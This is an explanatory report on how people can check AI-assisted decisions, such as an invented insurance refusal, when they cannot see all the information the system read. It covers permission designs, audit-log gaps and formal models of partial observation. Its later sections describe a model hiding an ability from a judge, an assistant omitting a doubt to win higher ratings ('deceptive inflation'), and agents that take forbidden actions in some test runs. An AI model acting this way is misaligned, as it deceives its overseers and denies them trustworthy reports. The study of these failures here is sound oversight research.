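# Inspecting the Information Behind AI Decisions When Access to It Is Restricted

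## What an AI system used, who may see it, and what inspection is for

Organisations use AI systems to help decide whether an insurer pays a claim, which applicants receive a grant, or what a brain scan shows. Many of these systems run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one fragment at a time. Before producing a recommendation, the system may read case files, internal notes, scores from other companies and instructions that its operator keeps private. The person who then has to check the result often has no right to read everything the system read. Access is usually restricted for a good reason, such as protecting someone else's privacy, so opening every file to everyone is not a reasonable solution. The problem is to work out how far a person can verify, contest or correct a decision without seeing all the information behind it.

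### What the model had in front of it

Engineers call the material behind a single answer the model's *context*. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens, or word fragments, that a model takes in when it generates text. In practical terms, context is everything the model received or fetched for one decision: documents, records, tool results, instructions and stored memory. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) has the same idea as an equation:

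$$C = \mathcal{A}(c_{\text{instr}}, c_{\text{know}}, c_{\text{tools}}, c_{\text{mem}}, c_{\text{state}}, c_{\text{query}})$$

The six parts are the operator's standing instructions, outside knowledge such as documents, descriptions of the tools the model can call, memory from earlier sessions, the current state of the user or the surroundings, and the request itself. The function $\mathcal{A}$ is the software that formats these parts and joins them. Someone who types a question into a chat window writes the request and may never see the other five parts.

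Most of the outside knowledge comes through *retrieval*. A model's training does not normally cover an insurer's private files, so when a question comes in, software searches those files for passages that look relevant and adds them to the context beside the question. In some systems, the model does the searching itself. These are agents, which Anthropic defines as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent may start with just file paths and saved queries, and open a document only when it seems useful. Because it chooses what to read as it works, nobody can settle in advance who would be allowed to see everything it reads.

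The context can also contain a summary where an inspector would expect the original document. Anthropic describes agents that delegate a search to a second model, which may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The model that makes the recommendation then never receives the original and relies on the summary, including any mistakes in it.

### An insurance claim with eight documents

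Take an invented case. A policyholder claims for water damage to a kitchen. The insurer's AI assistant reads eight items and recommends refusing the claim, and a claims handler has to approve or overturn that recommendation. She may open the claim form, the policy wording, the photographs and the repair estimate. The other four items are closed to her. (The assistant's instructions belong to the context too, but the example leaves them aside.)

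| Closed item | Why she may not open it | What the restriction protects |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud-team note | Her job permissions do not cover it | The investigation, and anyone who gave information to it |
| Another customer's file | Privacy law | That customer |
| Vendor's risk score | The vendor's trade secrecy | The vendor's method and its commercial value |
| Legal advice | Legal privilege | The insurer's freedom to consult its lawyers candidly |

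An *access policy* is any rule that decides who may read an item. The table lists four kinds, but there are others, such as government classification of documents and AI providers' rules about what they reveal. Another motive for restricting access is to stop people gaming the system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes keeping both the model and the scoring rubric inside sealed hardware, on the grounds that applicants cannot systematically exploit a model whose behavior they cannot observe. This motive is hard to reconcile with inspection, because it denies access to the people the system judges.

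Restrictions differ in who can lift them. The insurer can show the handler its own legal advice and can probably widen her access to the fraud note, but it isn't free to disclose the other customer's private information or the vendor's secret. Access can also come with conditions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends different terms for different material: ordinary system access for information about a company's structure, a confidentiality agreement for its procedures, and a clean room with time limits and session monitoring for technical secrets.

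Several people may want to inspect the information behind the recommendation, for different reasons. The *user* operates the system. A *reviewer* works inside the organisation and must approve, check or overturn what the system produces. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, here the policyholder. An *outside reviewer* is an auditor, evaluator or regulator who does not work for the organisation. The user and reviewer can be different people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental-health chatbot while trained staff watch the exchange for signs of danger. The claims handler is both user and reviewer. The policyholder probably sees the least, which is unfortunate because he knows things about the case that nobody at the insurer knows. If the fraud note is about another man with the same surname, for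 example, he would recognise the mistake immediately.

### Whose permissions the system uses

How the handler came to know less than her own assistant depends on whose access rights the assistant used.

A *user-permission system* can fetch only what the person using it may open. Microsoft describes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, as working this way. An *own-permission system* has its own access rights, which may exceed those of the people who use it or review its work. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, offers both designs. An "attended" agent works with the permissions that a signed-in user has delegated to it, while an "unattended" agent works with roles that an administrator has assigned to it. Elsewhere Microsoft calls the two patterns "assistive" and "autonomous", and gives monitoring network logs as a typical job for the autonomous kind.

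With a user-permission assistant, the handler's problem mostly disappears. The assistant would have read the form, the policy, the photographs and the estimate, and she could check its recommendation against the same four documents. The recommendation could still be wrong, but not because of a file she cannot open. The problem can return if a fraud investigator with wider access rights runs the assistant and passes its recommendation to her. None of this helps the policyholder, because the assistant never runs with the policyholder's access rights.

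An insurer could limit its assistant to the user's permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) favours something close to this, proposing that an employee's assistant can inherit the employee's document-access rights so that the company need not write its rules a second time for agents. But the assistant then works without the fraud note, and if the note is accurate, the insurer pays a fraudulent claim. There is also some evidence that models handle gaps in their records badly. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested six models on simulated office tasks in which the agent had to establish whether the requester had permission for an action. When the records showed that permission was lacking, the agents went ahead anyway in 3.5% of runs. When the researchers removed the deciding records, the figure was 10.3%. Four privacy tasks out of 27 produced most of those cases, and without them the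 difference shrinks to 1.8 percentage points and might be zero, so the result is more a warning about particular kinds of task than a general rule.

The best-known danger of own-permission systems is the opposite of the handler's trouble. Security researchers call it the confused deputy, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has a compact definition. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs of reader and resource. The danger exists when

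$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

*CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents in companies, is right that user access and agent access are not interchangeable. Suppose an employee who may not open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary. If an agent that may open it answers him, it has let him use its privileges. The handler's case is similar, because the agent may read the fraud note and she may not. Here the agent keeps the note secret but gives her a decision that may rest on it. Even if the agent never reveals the note, she still can't tell whether the decision rests on it. The distinction between user and agent access therefore matters as much for checking decisions as for preventing leaks.

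Agents do not enforce permissions perfectly. Across 12 models, Zhao and Lin found that agents refrained from the prohibited action in 88.0% of runs where the requester lacked permission, with individual models ranging from 62.7% to 99.1%. The two safest models also left 11.6% and 15.8% of legitimate tasks unfinished. The researchers had switched off a selected enforcement check so that a forbidden action could succeed, so these numbers measure the models' own judgement, and a company with working controls should do better.

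Inspection also depends on where the system enforces access rules. Systems with retrieval often either filter the documents before the model reads them or redact the final output, as *Permit* (2026) describes. A system that filters documents by the handler's own access rights is a user-permission system. With redaction, the handler sees a redacted text, but the model has already read everything.

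### Four tests of inspection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes or outputs create risks. It judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. In its framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer has the authority, permissions, skill and willingness to act, and that a workable intervention exists in the situation. The framework came out of discussions at a 2025 seminar, and the paper tries its template on four fields, including hiring and medical diagnosis. It does not measure how much each condition contributes.

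Restricted access blocks the first step. A handler cannot notice a wrong name in a note she cannot open, even with twenty years' experience and an excellent screen layout. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's federal office for information security, use a different list of requirements, taken from earlier research: knowledge of the system and of what an intervention would do, power to change the outcome, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. They also show that meeting the first requirement creates a security risk. An overseer needs detailed patient data to judge a medical recommendation, and a thief who steals her login may then be able to reach that data too.

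For a particular person and a particular decision, these conditions come down to four questions.

1. Can the person detect an error in what the system used or concluded?
2. Can the person contest a reason, by answering it with evidence or argument?
3. Can the person get the decision corrected?
4. Does the person know what the organisation withheld, or at least that it withheld something, and of what kind?

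The first and third follow the framework's division between monitoring and intervention. The second matters most to the affected person, who is not an overseer. The fourth applies only when access is restricted, because a handler who believes the assistant read four documents will check those four and think she has finished.

When every item is open to the reviewer, a good check might work like the one in *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents. Reviewers complete their own assessment before they see the AI's, then compare the two side by side, with excerpts from the source document and links to the policy clauses behind each result. The claims handler could check her four open items this way. For the closed items, she would see no excerpts, and the screen might not list those items at all.

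Passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. The handler may have full authority to overturn the refusal, and so pass the third test, but have no basis for doing so. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight becomes an illusion of control in this situation, where a person has the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. Software can help a little with the fourth test. In July 2026, Microsoft announced a standard message telling Copilot users that an organisational policy had restricted some content (Microsoft, 2026). The message covers cases where the policy stops Copilot from accessing, processing or returning the material. If the wording is identical in all three cases, the user learns that something is missing but cannot tell whether the assistant never read it or read it and withheld it, which is the distinction that matters to the handler.

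### Seeing the inputs and knowing the reasons

Suppose the insurer relents and lets the handler see all eight items. She reads the fraud note and realizes at once that it concerns the wrong man, but she still does not know whether it contributed to the refusal.

The standard description of how a language model produces an answer $Y$ from a context $C$, as the survey of context engineering sets it out, makes the difficulty plain:

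$$P_{\theta}(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_{\theta}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

Each new fragment $y_t$ depends on the fragments before it, the whole context, and $\theta$, the numbers the model learned in training. The formula does not distinguish the items in the context that mattered from those that did not, and the claims handler could not read $\theta$ as she would a document.

Finding an item in the context does not show that the model used it. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, though the decline is gentler in some models than in others. The survey lists unfaithfulness to the input among the known faults of language models. It also reports that models can produce the expected answer even after the relevant information is deleted, by piecing it together from other clues and from training. The assistant might suspect fraud because of the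 vendor's score, even without the note.

A better method is to change one thing and run the system again. Zhao and Lin did this with 28 tasks, changing only the fact that determined whether the action was permitted and keeping the request, the requester, the tools and the other records the same. The agents completed the task in 89.5% of runs when the requester had permission, and took the forbidden action in 3.8% when the requester did not. This is strong evidence that the outcome depended on that fact, though Zhao and Lin note that it does not identify the internal process behind the outcome. In the insurance case, somebody with access to the fraud note could remove it and rerun the assistant several times. If the assistant then paid the claim, the note made the difference. If it still refused, the result would be less clear, because the risk score might reflect the same suspicion and be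 enough to cause a refusal without the note.

When asked to explain a recommendation, the assistant generates more text, which may not match what drove the recommendation. Gaube and colleagues reviewed research on explanations and transparency and concluded that neither guarantees real understanding or reliable intervention.

The four tests differ in how much they depend on inputs and on reasons. Detecting a wrong name in a file requires access to the file. To contest a refusal, a person needs to know the reason for it, which can be useful even if they have seen no files. Some laws entitle the policyholder to an explanation, and if the insurer tells him that the leak began before his cover did, he can answer with a plumber's invoice. But if the mistaken fraud note tipped the recommendation, the invoice rebuts the stated reason while the note remains, and the assistant may well recommend refusal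 again on another ground.

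## What deployed systems record and whom they let read it

Before rerunning the assistant without the fraud note, a reviewer must first establish that the assistant read it. The usual place to check is the *audit log*, a stored record of what a system did, fetched and produced. Microsoft documents each field in the log of its Copilot assistant, so we can trace one request and see what would remain for a reviewer months later.

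### One request, from sign-in to log entry

Suppose the claims handler asks Copilot whether the policy covers the leak. Copilot works under the account she signed in with. According to Microsoft, the log records the user, the time and the application, among other things, so a later reviewer can recover all three. The user entry identifies an account, but someone else may have been using it.

Copilot then applies the permission filter, which excludes anything the handler isn't allowed to open. For encrypted files, the user needs the right to extract text as well as the right to view it, according to Microsoft's documentation for Purview, its compliance software. The handler might therefore be able to read an encrypted letter that Copilot can't use in its answer.

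A reviewer can recover only part of what the filter did. If a policy blocked a file, the log can show which policy it was and that the attempt failed, which is more detail than the user gets from Copilot's standard message about restricted content. Microsoft's list of fields describes no entry for files the handler never had permission to open, so the reviewer would have to work out what the handler's permissions were that day.

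Retrieval leaves a fuller record. For each file that Copilot used, the log gives the name, location and type, any sensitivity label (a tag such as "confidential"), and whether Copilot read, created or changed the file. The common fields don't include the passage that reached the model or the version of the file. If the model reads the repair estimate on Monday and a builder corrects it on Tuesday, a reviewer who opens it on Wednesday can see the original figures only if the file store keeps old versions.

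For the answer itself, the log holds the model's name and version and an identification number for the question and for each response, but not their wording. Microsoft stores the wording in the user's mailbox, where an organisation's legal search tools can find it. On one page, Microsoft describes prompts and responses as part of the audit log, but on another it explains that the log for agents that customers build in Copilot Studio contains only an identifier for the transcript, and that a separate tool "attempts to retrieve the chat text". The list of fields fits the second description. So does CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a practitioner's guide, which explains that an entry shows that a conversation happened and which files it involved, without the wording.

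Any source links that Copilot displayed are part of its response, so a reviewer needs the response text to see what it cited. The log's separate list of files may include some that the response didn't mention.

*Control 3.1*, a third-party guide that cites Microsoft's documentation, gives 180 days as the default retention period for Copilot interactions, unless the organisation sets a longer one. If the policyholder complains seven months after the refusal, the entry may no longer exist.

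### Seeing an interaction and reading it

Purview separates permission to see that an interaction took place from permission to read it. These rows come from Microsoft's published table of permissions. The Global Administrator is normally the most powerful account in an organisation, and the Security Reader role is for people who monitor but don't make changes.

| Activity | Global Administrator | Security Reader | Additional role that allows it |
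|---|---|---|---|
| See that an AI interaction took place | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Read the prompt and response | No | No | AI Content Viewer or Content Explorer Content Viewer |
| See a user's risk level | No | No | Insider Risk Management Analyst or Investigator |
| See file details in a data risk assessment | No | No | Content Explorer Content Viewer or List Viewer |

The older version of the tool, which Microsoft has since replaced, has the same split. Even the person who runs the whole system must take a deliberate step to read an employee's conversations, though whoever assigns these roles in the organisation may be able to give themselves one.

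Microsoft recommends giving people the roles with the fewest permissions but doesn't otherwise explain the split. The likely reason is privacy, since employees type customers' medical details into an assistant, and sometimes their own complaints about a manager. Purview's tool for monitoring workplace communications also protects privacy, by replacing usernames with pseudonyms by default. A second reason matters more for restricted documents. When an answer quotes the insurer's legal advice, the stored answer becomes another copy of that advice, which a different set of people can open.

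All these roles are for security and compliance staff. The claims handler has none of them, so she would have to ask a colleague what the log contains. That colleague might be able to tell her that the assistant opened a fraud note, but be unable to read the note or the answer.

### Logs that omit content by default

An insurer that builds its own agent has to decide what to record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for the records that software keeps about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies them to language models. A span is the record of one operation, such as a search or a call to a model. Under this convention, logging tools should not capture the model's instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but should let the operator opt in. The text of a search, the documents it returns, and the arguments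 and results of tool calls are also opt-in.

The convention's reasons are that content is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, and regulations may apply to it. An organisation may also need different access rules for operational data and users' data. For example, an engineer investigating a slow agent doesn't need to read a customer's claim. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed logging tools to capture prompts but required them to offer a way to turn this off, because users might enter personal information. The newer version is stricter because it captures no content unless the operator turns capture on.

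For the insurance claim, the default record would contain the model's name, an identifier for the database the agent searched, and the names of the tools it called. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also recommends recording the number of input and output tokens. None of this identifies a document, so the default record holds less than Copilot's log. Even an operator who opts in to recording the retrieved documents may get only an identifier and a relevance score for each one, which the convention sets as the minimum.

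For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the log. The content and the log can then have different access rules, much as in Purview. This seems right for restricted material because it preserves the evidence for people authorized to see it without exposing it to everyone who maintains the system.

### What a log without content can settle

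In the earlier case, where a fraud investigator runs Copilot and passes its recommendation to the handler, the log entry for his session would list the fraud note by name. The entry would show that the assistant opened the note, when, under whose account and with which version of the model. It may also reveal an error without anyone opening a file, for example if the note's name contains another customer's claim number, or if the policy wording is last year's edition. The handler would have something specific to ask about, which largely meets the fourth test, knowing what the organisation withheld. File names can reveal secrets too, so the insurer might show her only the type of each file she can't open.

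A default OpenTelemetry record supports weaker conclusions. If it shows a call to a tool named after the vendor's risk score, the reviewer learns that the agent requested the score, but not what the score was. If the handler's four open documents total 6,000 tokens and the record shows 15,000 input tokens, the model probably received a good deal of text that the handler has not seen, although its instructions and tool descriptions would account for some of the difference.

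Neither record can establish that the fraud note changed the recommendation. A complete log that does not contain the note would be more informative, because it would show that the assistant did not read the note in that session. The handler could then rule out the note as an influence, unless another file repeated its contents.

A log's completeness depends first on settings. Microsoft explains that Copilot interactions appear in Purview's activity list only if the organisation has switched on auditing, and that capturing prompts and responses from other companies' AI applications requires a separate policy. In Copilot Studio, organisations can disable audit logs for agents and set retention rules that stop the system keeping the text of messages. The model's supplier may hold a copy, but perhaps not for long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that large AI vendors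 offer, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content.

Documentation describes what an organisation can switch on, but not how many organisations do so, who holds the content-reading role at a particular insurer, or whether anyone there ever looks at the log. The handler or an outside reviewer would have to get the last two facts from the insurer.

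### The file names missing in 2025

A log can also be incomplete even when every setting is right. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio describes noticing on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes used a file without recording the file's name in the audit log. He reported the fault to Microsoft, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

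The repair seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an independent test after the release, in which the file names appeared in the log again. This was only one test, but it directly targeted the fault.

heise's *AI assistant* notes that another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the fault at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, before Korman reported it. Korman found it by accident while testing his own company's product, and he argues that ordinary users could have triggered it unintentionally. So a file name missing from the log of a Copilot session in that period is poor evidence that Copilot didn't read the file.

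Korman and Microsoft then disagreed about whether to tell customers. He asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's published policy was different. According to heise, Microsoft had promised the previous year to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. Microsoft answered that it had rated this flaw "important", one step below critical. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

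Korman concedes that refusing to assign a number fits Microsoft's policy for flaws with that rating. He objects that customers still needed to know, since some rely on these logs to comply with health-privacy law or as evidence in lawsuits. Most of the published detail comes from Korman, who had reason to be annoyed, but his argument is good. An automatic repair corrects new entries but doesn't warn customers about the old ones, and only the customers know which past investigations depended on those.

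A second gap affected the records of changes to agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log some administrative actions, including changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but by March 2026 two of the four kinds of event Datadog had reported were again sometimes missing from the log. A reviewer who relied on that log might not discover that someone had changed what an agent recorded.

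Some organisations may be unsure they want a complete log. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record of the files Copilot opened could give the other side in a lawsuit a reason to demand those files. An insurer might prefer to keep less, because the list that helps the claims handler could also help the policyholder's lawyer.

### One answer and several readers

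In the cases so far, the person who asked the question was the only one who read the answer. In a shared chat channel, the assistant may fetch documents with one person's permissions and post the answer where many people can read it. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) repeats an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A finance chief connects an agent to a channel under her own account. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary. This is the confused deputy problem again, but here everyone in the channel can read the answer.

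Kolhe proposes that the system identify everyone who will see the answer before it fetches anything, and then fetch only what all of them may open. If $A_i$ is the set of items that recipient $i$ may open, the agent may use

$$F = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \cdots \cap A_n$$

Suppose the handler, a fraud investigator and one of the insurer's lawyers discuss the water-damage claim in a channel, with the following permissions.

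| Item | Handler | Investigator | Lawyer | Usable in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repair estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fraud-team note | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vendor's risk score | No | Yes | No | No |
| Legal advice | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another customer's file | No | No | No | No |

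The handler may open four items, the investigator six and the lawyer four, but in the channel the assistant may use only the three that all of them may open. If the handler asks there whether the photographs support the repair estimate, the assistant cannot answer, although it could have answered her or the investigator in private. It also cannot discuss the suspected fraud or the legal advice, which may be why they set up the channel. Each new reader either leaves the set of usable items unchanged or makes it smaller. If a trainee who may open only the policy wording joins, the assistant can use only that document.

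In return, every reader can check the answer against its sources, as the handler can with a user-permission assistant. Kolhe prefers this rule to removing sensitive material from a finished answer, because the model never receives anything that some readers are not allowed to see. As Kolhe acknowledges, the rule depends on accurate permissions. It also depends on knowing the audience in advance, so it does not account for someone who joins the channel a week later and scrolls back. Kolhe works on AI-agent security at Okta, which sells it, and offers no measurement of how many useful answers an organisation would lose under the rule.

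### Citations, reasoning and hidden instructions

A handler who cannot see the log may still see the citations beside the answer. Ansari examined documentation from AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as it stood on 22 May 2026, and found that all four offer some way of linking an answer to its sources. The model generates the citations in all four cases, and none of the vendors makes them tamper-evident (able to reveal later alteration), though technical methods for doing so exist. Ansari also rated retrieval logs and citations against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability. They were adequate against none, partly effective against four and inadequate against two, while the other six did not apply. The ratings are largely one person's judgements, since a second rater checked only seven of the survey's twenty mechanisms.

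A citation to clause 7 of the policy therefore shows that the model produced a pointer to clause 7. The handler can open the clause to check whether it exists and supports the sentence beside it. She cannot tell from a correct citation whether the fraud note also influenced the answer, because the model may have used the note without citing it. Comparing the citations with the log would help. If the log lists five files and the answer cites two, she can ask about the other three, though some of them may have been irrelevant.

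Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and vendors differ in how much of it they show. According to Ansari, OpenAI deliberately withholds the raw text for safety and provides summaries instead. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console but gives other companies' software only an unreadable cryptographic signature that protects the reasoning from alteration between turns. Anthropic can return the raw reasoning, a summary or only a signature, depending on the setting. AWS passes on what the underlying provider supplies. This is a second-hand account of documentation from May 2026, and vendors may treat different models differently, so an insurer would need to check the terms for the model it runs.

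The handler sees only the part of this that the insurer's software displays. Even the raw text might mislead her, just as an explanation might, because current evidence does not establish that it reflects what the model computed, according to Ansari.

The operator's hidden instructions are even harder to recover. OpenTelemetry makes recording them opt-in and warns that they may contain sensitive information. The common fields in Copilot's log include an agent's name and version, but not the text of its instructions. None of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's survey shows those instructions to users. A reviewer might therefore learn which version of the agent handled the claim but have to ask the insurer for that version's instructions. Those instructions could matter more than any of the eight documents. If the insurer had told its assistant to recommend refusing every water-damage claim that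 arrived without a plumber's report, that instruction would explain the refusal but would not appear in any list of files.

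## What formal models prove about a reviewer who sees only part

Even with a complete log, the claims handler would still have to make a decision about a note she cannot open. Her situation is an example of *partial observability*, in which a reviewer sees only some of what determined a decision or followed from it. Mathematical models can show what a reviewer in her position could never do and what kinds of extra information would change that, though they cannot measure how often an insurer's assistant is wrong.

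### Cases that look the same

Suppose two refused claims look identical to the handler. The forms, photographs and estimates show nothing unusual, and the assistant gives the same reason for both refusals. One refusal rests on a fraud note about the policyholder, and the other on a note about a stranger with the same surname. Any rule she applies to what she can see will give both claims the same result.

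Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states this limit as a lemma. Write $P(s)$ for what the reviewer perceives of case $s$, and let her verdict $f$ be any function $g$ of what she perceives. Then

$$f(s) = g(P(s)), \quad \text{so} \quad P(s) = P(s') \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) = f(s')$$

The proof takes one line and assumes nothing about the reviewer's intelligence or experience. Spending more time on the same four documents helps only if she had overlooked a difference in them.

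Some invented numbers show what this costs. The assistant refuses 100 claims that look alike to the handler. Of these refusals, 70 are right and 30 rest on a fraud note about the wrong person. If she upholds them all, she is right 70 times and corrects no errors. She could overturn a few at random, but if she overturns a share $p$ of them, the number she gets right is on average

$$70(1-p) + 30p = 70 - 40p$$

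Overturning ten at random therefore lowers her total to 66. That total treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If refusing an honest customer is more than 7/3 times as bad as paying a false claim, she should overturn all 100. Either way, she has no basis for treating any of these claims differently from the others.

To do better, she needs information that helps her tell the cases apart. One possibility is a *gist*, a summary of restricted material that lets someone respond to it without reading it (courts sometimes require one). Suppose the insurer gives her the year of birth on each fraud note, and this exposes 24 of the 30 errors with no false alarms. She overturns those 24 and upholds the other 76, of which 70 are right, so she gets 94 cases right. The six errors she misses involve strangers born in the same year as the policyholder. If the gist exposed the same 24 errors but also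 raised false alarms, each false alarm would lose her one right decision, so she would still do better than upholding everything if there were fewer than 24 of them.

The insurer can instead appoint a *cleared reader*, someone allowed to read the restricted items on behalf of a person who is not. If she checks 20 of the 100 files, chosen at random, she finds and corrects six errors on average.

| Method | Errors corrected | Right decisions out of 100 |
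|---|---|---|
| Uphold everything | 0 | 70 |
| Overturn ten at random | 3 on average | 66 on average |
| Cleared reader checks 20 at random | 6 on average | 76 on average |
| Gist | 24 | 94 |
| Gist, then a cleared reader checks 20 of the remaining 76 | 25.6 on average | 95.6 on average |

The cleared reader would have to read 80 files to match the gist. But her sample lets the insurer estimate how many refusals are wrong, which the gist may not. She cannot tell from the handler's documents whether the number is 3 or 30, so without a sample, nobody might realise that a gist was worth the trouble. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, since it would usually contain three to nine errors.

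### A judge who reads only the final answer

Mahran uses this lemma to develop a theory of what an evaluator can learn about a model from its replies. Each observer groups together all possible cases that look the same to that observer. These groups, called cells, make up the observer's *partition*. One partition is finer than another if it makes all the same distinctions and more.

In the paper's worked example, a judge marks solutions to problems. The reasoning in a solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty kinds of solution. The judge reads only the final answer, so she can sort solutions into only ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed kind with the same answer. A longer marking scheme that still used only the answer would not split any of these cells.

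The judge then gives four models what Mahran calls the echo test. She sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to her as that solution.

| What the model reads | Kinds of solution it can tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 20 | Can pass every time |
| Answer only | 10 | Can pass every time |
| Answer only, but it misreads 8 as 3 | 9 | Fails on a 3 or an 8 |
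| Reasoning and answer, but it misreads 8 as 3 | 18 | Fails on a 3 or an 8 |

The model that reads everything can ignore the reasoning and always reply with a valid solution that has the right digit, which makes its replies identical to those of the model that reads only answers. Passing shows that a model makes at least the distinctions the judge makes, but not whether it makes more. If the judge took failure as a sign that a model was hiding an ability, she would accuse the two models that misread a digit and clear the one that was hiding one.

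For the claims handler, the open documents correspond to the final answer and the fraud note to the reasoning. An assistant that detected the wrong name and left it out would give her the same recommendation as one that never detected it. If she could read only the open documents, she could test the assistant on hundreds more claims without learning which kind she had.

A second observer can help, even one who sees the reasoning but not the answer. Alone, that observer can sort solutions into only two cells, but by combining what they see, the observer and the judge can tell all twenty kinds of solution apart. Mahran proves that an extra observer helps a group distinguish more cases exactly when that observer can separate some pair that all the others confuse. By this test, a second claims handler with the same permissions adds nothing, though she might catch the first one's slips. A clerk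 cleared to read only the names on fraud notes would add a great deal. Even with both observers, the judge cannot determine a model's motives, because a model that keeps hiding its ability by always answering "valid" now fails on every flawed solution, just as a model that cannot read reasoning does.

The theory also explains why a log is useful alongside the assistant's own explanation. The assistant writes the explanation, so it controls that source. According to Mahran, a model that controls one source can mislead an evaluator only about distinctions that no other source captures. The evaluator can therefore use the log to find a file that the explanation leaves out, but not to refute a claim that the fraud note did not affect the decision. This result holds only if the evaluator compares the sources and the model does not interfere with the others.

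Other parts of the theory need stronger assumptions. The lemma itself needs only a verdict that depends on what the observer perceives. The rule about extra observers follows almost directly from the definitions, although it assumes that the observers pool everything they see, and confidentiality may prevent a cleared reader from doing that. The conclusions about testing models are more fragile:

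- A pass guarantees the model's minimum ability only if the judge tries every case, which Mahran concedes is infeasible.
- A failure shows that the model lacks an ability only if the model was trying to pass.
- The model must carry nothing over from one question to the next, so the results do not cover an assistant with memory.
- A model that replies at random may pass by luck on two cases it cannot tell apart. The chance is at most one in four, and at most $4^{-m}$ if the judge tries each case $m$ times.

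The proof that a model can hide an ability shows only that there are replies that would hide it. A real model would have to work out what its judge can see and then produce those replies. The theory also assumes that an observer either can or cannot tell two cases apart, whereas a tired claims handler may half notice a difference. Mahran applies the theory to other researchers' experiments and offers predictions, but has not tested those predictions.

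### Training an assistant on partial views

So far the assistant has behaved the same way whatever the handler could see. That may change if the developer uses her ratings to train it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the model did. The researchers point out that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read.

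In their model, the AI sees the whole situation, while the rater sees an observation and forms a belief about what happened. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value the rater expects after seeing the observation that $s$ produces. A *policy* $\pi$ is a way of behaving, and $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ are the averages of these two values under that policy. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, and the developer has unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is the one that looks best to the rater on average.

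She can err in two directions, by overestimating or underestimating:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over either term means its average under a policy. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

**Deceptive inflation** occurs when the policy increases overestimation and looks better to the rater:

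$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) > \bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

**Overjustification** occurs when the policy reduces underestimation but is truly worse:

$$\bar{E}^{-}(\pi) < \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Invented scores for the insurer's assistant show the difference. Each pair of rows compares the better behaviour with the one that training would favour.

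| Behaviour | True value | Value to the handler | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a doubt about the name in the fraud note | 8 | 8 | None |
| Leaves the doubt out | 6 | 9 | Overestimates by 3 |
| Checks the name and sends a short summary | 8 | 5 | Underestimates by 3 |
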